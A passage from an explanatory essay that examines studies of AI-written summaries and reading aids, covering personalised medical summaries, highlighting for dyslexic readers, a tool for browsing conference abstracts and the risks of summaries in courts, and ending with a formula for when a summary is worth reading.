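| GPT-5.2 | The same answers as a first-person story | 0.923 | 0.488 | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (small) | None | 0.919 | 0.596 | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (small) | Survey answers | 0.865 | 0.456 | 0% |
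| Qwen3-4B (small) | The same answers as a first-person story | 0.864 | 0.534 | 6.5% |

When given information about the reader, both models were slightly less faithful to the abstract, and what they added was much less reliable. A low score doesn't prove an explanation false, since five passages can't cover everything. The bias figures are even less certain, because the automatic judge agreed with most of the medical annotators on only 60% of the summaries they checked. The 50 participants read a separate set of summaries, which GPT-5.2 had fitted to their questions rather than to a profile, so the gain in comprehension and the loss of accuracy were measured on different texts.

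Readers could hardly have judged this drawback for themselves. They rated the personalised summaries as more faithful than the expert-written ones (4.28 against 4.05 out of 5), and their quality ratings were almost unrelated to how much they had understood.

Five people scored at least two points lower with the personalised summaries, so Chan and colleagues read their chats. In one, the chatbot described what health programmes in childcare centres often include, and the reader then chose answers that contradicted the review's finding of little or no effect on children's diet or exercise. Another chat emphasised that a treatment was recommended for children over two. When the test asked which children faced safety concerns, the reader picked the older ones instead of those under two. These five people had averaged 11 out of 12 on the expert-written summaries, so some of the drop is probably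 chance.

Someone who can't follow the source can ask the chatbot again, but the same model will answer. Comparing two independently written summaries would be more useful. Even without understanding the source, a reader can notice that the summaries conflict, as Glassman did with the two doses of folate. The conflict doesn't show which summary is right, so the reader still needs a pharmacist or doctor to judge.

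An expert can also check a summary before readers see it. Doctors needed 10 to 25 minutes to correct each of Kambhamettu and colleagues' linked summaries, whereas medical writers spend an average of more than 165 minutes writing one plain-language summary, according to research Chan and colleagues cite. Checking doesn't remove every risk, though. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that laypeople can misinterpret AI medical advice that experts consider accurate.

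Many dyslexic readers struggle mainly with getting through the words, so a reading aid can keep the original text. *Let AI Read First* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested LARF, which uses GPT-4 to mark up a text without changing its wording. GPT-4 is prompted to bold every date, number, place and name, highlight passages that sum up a paragraph, and underline anything unusual. In the bridge paragraph, LARF should bold the "thirty" in the pedestrian limit because it is a number, whereas greying could leave it pale.

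The study recruited 150 people with diagnosed or suspected dyslexia, and 148 passed an attention check. All read the same 338-word passage about an Egyptian pyramid. One group read it as plain text, another with LARF's marks, and a third in Bionic Reading, a commercial format that bolds the first letters of words.

| Average result | Plain text | Bionic Reading | LARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 118 seconds | 123 seconds | 118 seconds |
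| Recall questions (out of 6) | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.71 |
| Details remembered (out of 10) | 5.51 | 4.96 | 5.87 |
| People who identified both true statements about the passage | 65% | 67% | 73% |

Of the first three measures, only the score for details differed significantly (p = 0.034), and that test compared all three groups at once. LARF's lead over plain text was 0.36 points, which is small given that scores within each group typically varied by more than two. The claim that LARF significantly improves reading performance therefore overstates the results. People with severe dyslexia seemed to gain more, but Zhao and colleagues examined that only after the experiment.

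LARF's readers can recover from a bad mark because every word is still there. Noticing a bad mark may be harder, since people who find plain text exhausting have the most reason to read only the marked parts. The experiment had no group with randomly placed marks, so it can't show whether it matters which parts are marked.

### When there is too much text

AbstractExplorer (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for reading across the 1,057 abstracts from CHI 2024, a conference on human-computer interaction. If each abstract has 150 words, reading them all would take 11 hours at four words a second.

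A language model sorts every sentence in the abstracts by purpose, such as describing a gap in earlier research, a method or a finding. The reader picks one purpose and sees all the matching sentences in the authors' own words. The model also splits each sentence into phrases and gives each phrase one of nine roles, such as "participants". The screen shows the roles in different colours. Sentences with the same pattern of roles appear together, with matching phrases aligned in columns. Clicking a sentence opens the full abstract.

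This keeps the variety that a single summary would replace with a generalisation. Gu and colleagues imagine a researcher who wonders how many people usually take part in CHI studies. In the participants column she finds numbers as high as 1,500. The neighbouring phrases show that the largest numbers come mainly from surveys, and when she filters for qualitative studies, most have around 12. A summary might have given her one typical number without showing why the numbers vary. The phrases also keep the hedges and tenses of the original abstracts, along with any exaggeration in them.

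The tool does not keep the sentences of each abstract in their original order, so a reader may not be able to tell what "They" or "This approach" refers to at the start of a sentence. This was the most common fault in the extracts that Zhang, Wan and Bansal studied. With this tool, the reader can see the missing context with one click.

In the first of two studies, 24 people skimmed sentences with different combinations of the colours, the ordering and the alignment while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The results here come from passages of the paper on the annotation site Hypothesis. Eleven people preferred all three features together, six preferred plain sentences, five preferred the version without alignment, and one person preferred each of the other two versions. Eleven people found the full version the least mentally demanding, and 11 chose the plain one. The paper concludes that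 the features work best together, but 13 of the 24 people preferred another version.

In the second study, 16 researchers used the finished tool on the whole collection. They could read across a larger and more varied set of abstracts and found it easier to see how papers were related. The study of 24 people covered reading patterns, preferences and effort, so it can't show whether people catch the model's mistakes.

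Some mistakes should be easy to notice, such as a phrase about software in a column of participants. But if the model files a sentence under the wrong purpose, that sentence is missing from the list where it belongs, and a reader won't notice one gap among a thousand rows. The keyword filter can also hide papers because it finds only exact matches, so a search for "VR" would miss an abstract that mentions only "virtual reality". During the tool's design, one researcher said of AI-run searches that without a way to verify the results, "there's no way for me to know what I have missed".

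A reader can easily check any single sentence and recover from an error in it, since the abstract it summarizes takes under a minute to read. To check the collection as a whole, they could read a random sample of 30 abstracts in about 19 minutes. If the model had sorted all 30 correctly, its error rate would probably be below 10%, because a model with a 10% error rate would get all 30 right only about 4% of the time. This check estimates how often the model fails, but doesn't find the particular paper that an error has hidden.

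### When someone else depends on the reader

A person harmed by a bad summary of a case file has no say in whether the judge reads the whole file. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue that the ordinary chat window is a poor tool for courts because it gives one answer from one model, hides how much the answer could have varied and makes it hard to keep a proper record. They worry that summaries of long legal documents will omit critical details or present facts without their context, and would prefer to give judges the whole document with the important parts emphasised.

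Their evidence comes mainly from two cases about the meaning of words. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In March 2025 Nielsen and colleagues put the question to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 ten times each. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice, while Gemini 1.5 leaned towards no all ten times.

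A judge who cannot read the full case file would do better with one summary from each of several companies than with many from the same one. If each summary had a 60% chance of omitting a certain fact, and the summaries were independent, five of them would all omit it only about 8% of the time, and the judge could read five 200-word summaries in about four minutes. But ten answers from Gemini gave the same impression as one, as did ten from GPT-4, and only comparing the models showed that the answer was in doubt.

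In the other case, Newsom asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means and looked for what the answers had in common. Nielsen and colleagues repeated this with a program that colours similar sentences across the 30 answers, and found the same basic definition in all of them. Another view greys out the wording the answers share, so that the differences stand out. This view seems better for summaries, because a fact included in only one of five summaries may be the one the judge needs.

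Agreement between models can also mislead people. Nielsen and colleagues warn that consistent answers may all be wrong, and cite research in which such answers made people doubt their own correct beliefs. They also cite an earlier experiment in which displays of the kind they favour did not distort legal judgement, but they report no trial with judges reading case files.

Without a summary, readers may skim the document rather than read it carefully. Of the 22 legal professionals Swoopes and colleagues interviewed, 15 skim long documents often or very often, although one called skimming "an invitation to [make] mistakes". Some read an AI summary first. Others read the document first and use the summary to confirm their understanding, which saves little time but lets them notice what the summary left out.

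The parties to a case could notice omissions that a judge can't. A defendant would see that a summary had left out their illness at the time of the offence, but only if the court showed them the summary. Nielsen and colleagues recommend software that saves every prompt and answer in a file that others can open. A court could give this file to both sides before deciding, since they have the knowledge and the motive to find mistakes, though it might then also have to hear arguments about the summary.

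Disclosure rules for lawyers may not be a good model for this. Nielsen and colleagues looked at 20 recent filings before California judges who have rules on AI use, and none disclosed any. Perhaps none of those lawyers had used AI, but Nielsen and colleagues suspect that many keep quiet for fear of looking careless.

### When the alternative is not reading at all

An imperfect summary can still be better than nothing. Even the abstractive bridge summary tells a cyclist to take another route.

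Comparing a summary with no reading also changes which errors matter most. Omissions are a serious problem for someone who would otherwise have read the source, but most do no harm to someone who would have read nothing. A teacher who never sees the bridge report doesn't know about the limit of thirty either. Hallucinations and misrepresentations can leave people worse off than if they had read nothing. So can an omission that turns a condition into a reassurance, as when a summary says "They judged the bridge safe for people on foot" and leaves out the limit.

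How accurate the summary must be depends on the stakes. Let *b* be the benefit of a correct summary and *c* the harm of a wrong one, both compared with reading nothing. If the summary is right with probability *p*, it is worth reading when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

If a wrong summary does as much harm as a correct one does good, summaries need to be right more than half the time. If a wrong one does nine times as much harm, which could be true of a drug dose, they need to be right more than 90% of the time. This favours short summaries that keep to the source over fuller ones with added explanations, because such explanations were the least reliable part of the summaries in the *RELAY* test.

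The argument depends on the person having no intention of reading the full text. Some summaries probably replace reading that people would otherwise have done, since Pew Research Center found that people clicked on search results less often when the page had an AI summary. There seem to be no experiments that include a group with nothing to read. Chan and colleagues, for example, compared two kinds of summary. The closest evidence that a summary helps people who would otherwise give up is Etkin and colleagues' finding that weaker readers understood more from a summary than from the full passage.

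The argument doesn't apply to a judge, who has a duty to read the file. The formula also assumes that the same person gets the benefit and bears the harm, but in court the judge saves time while a mistake harms the defendant.
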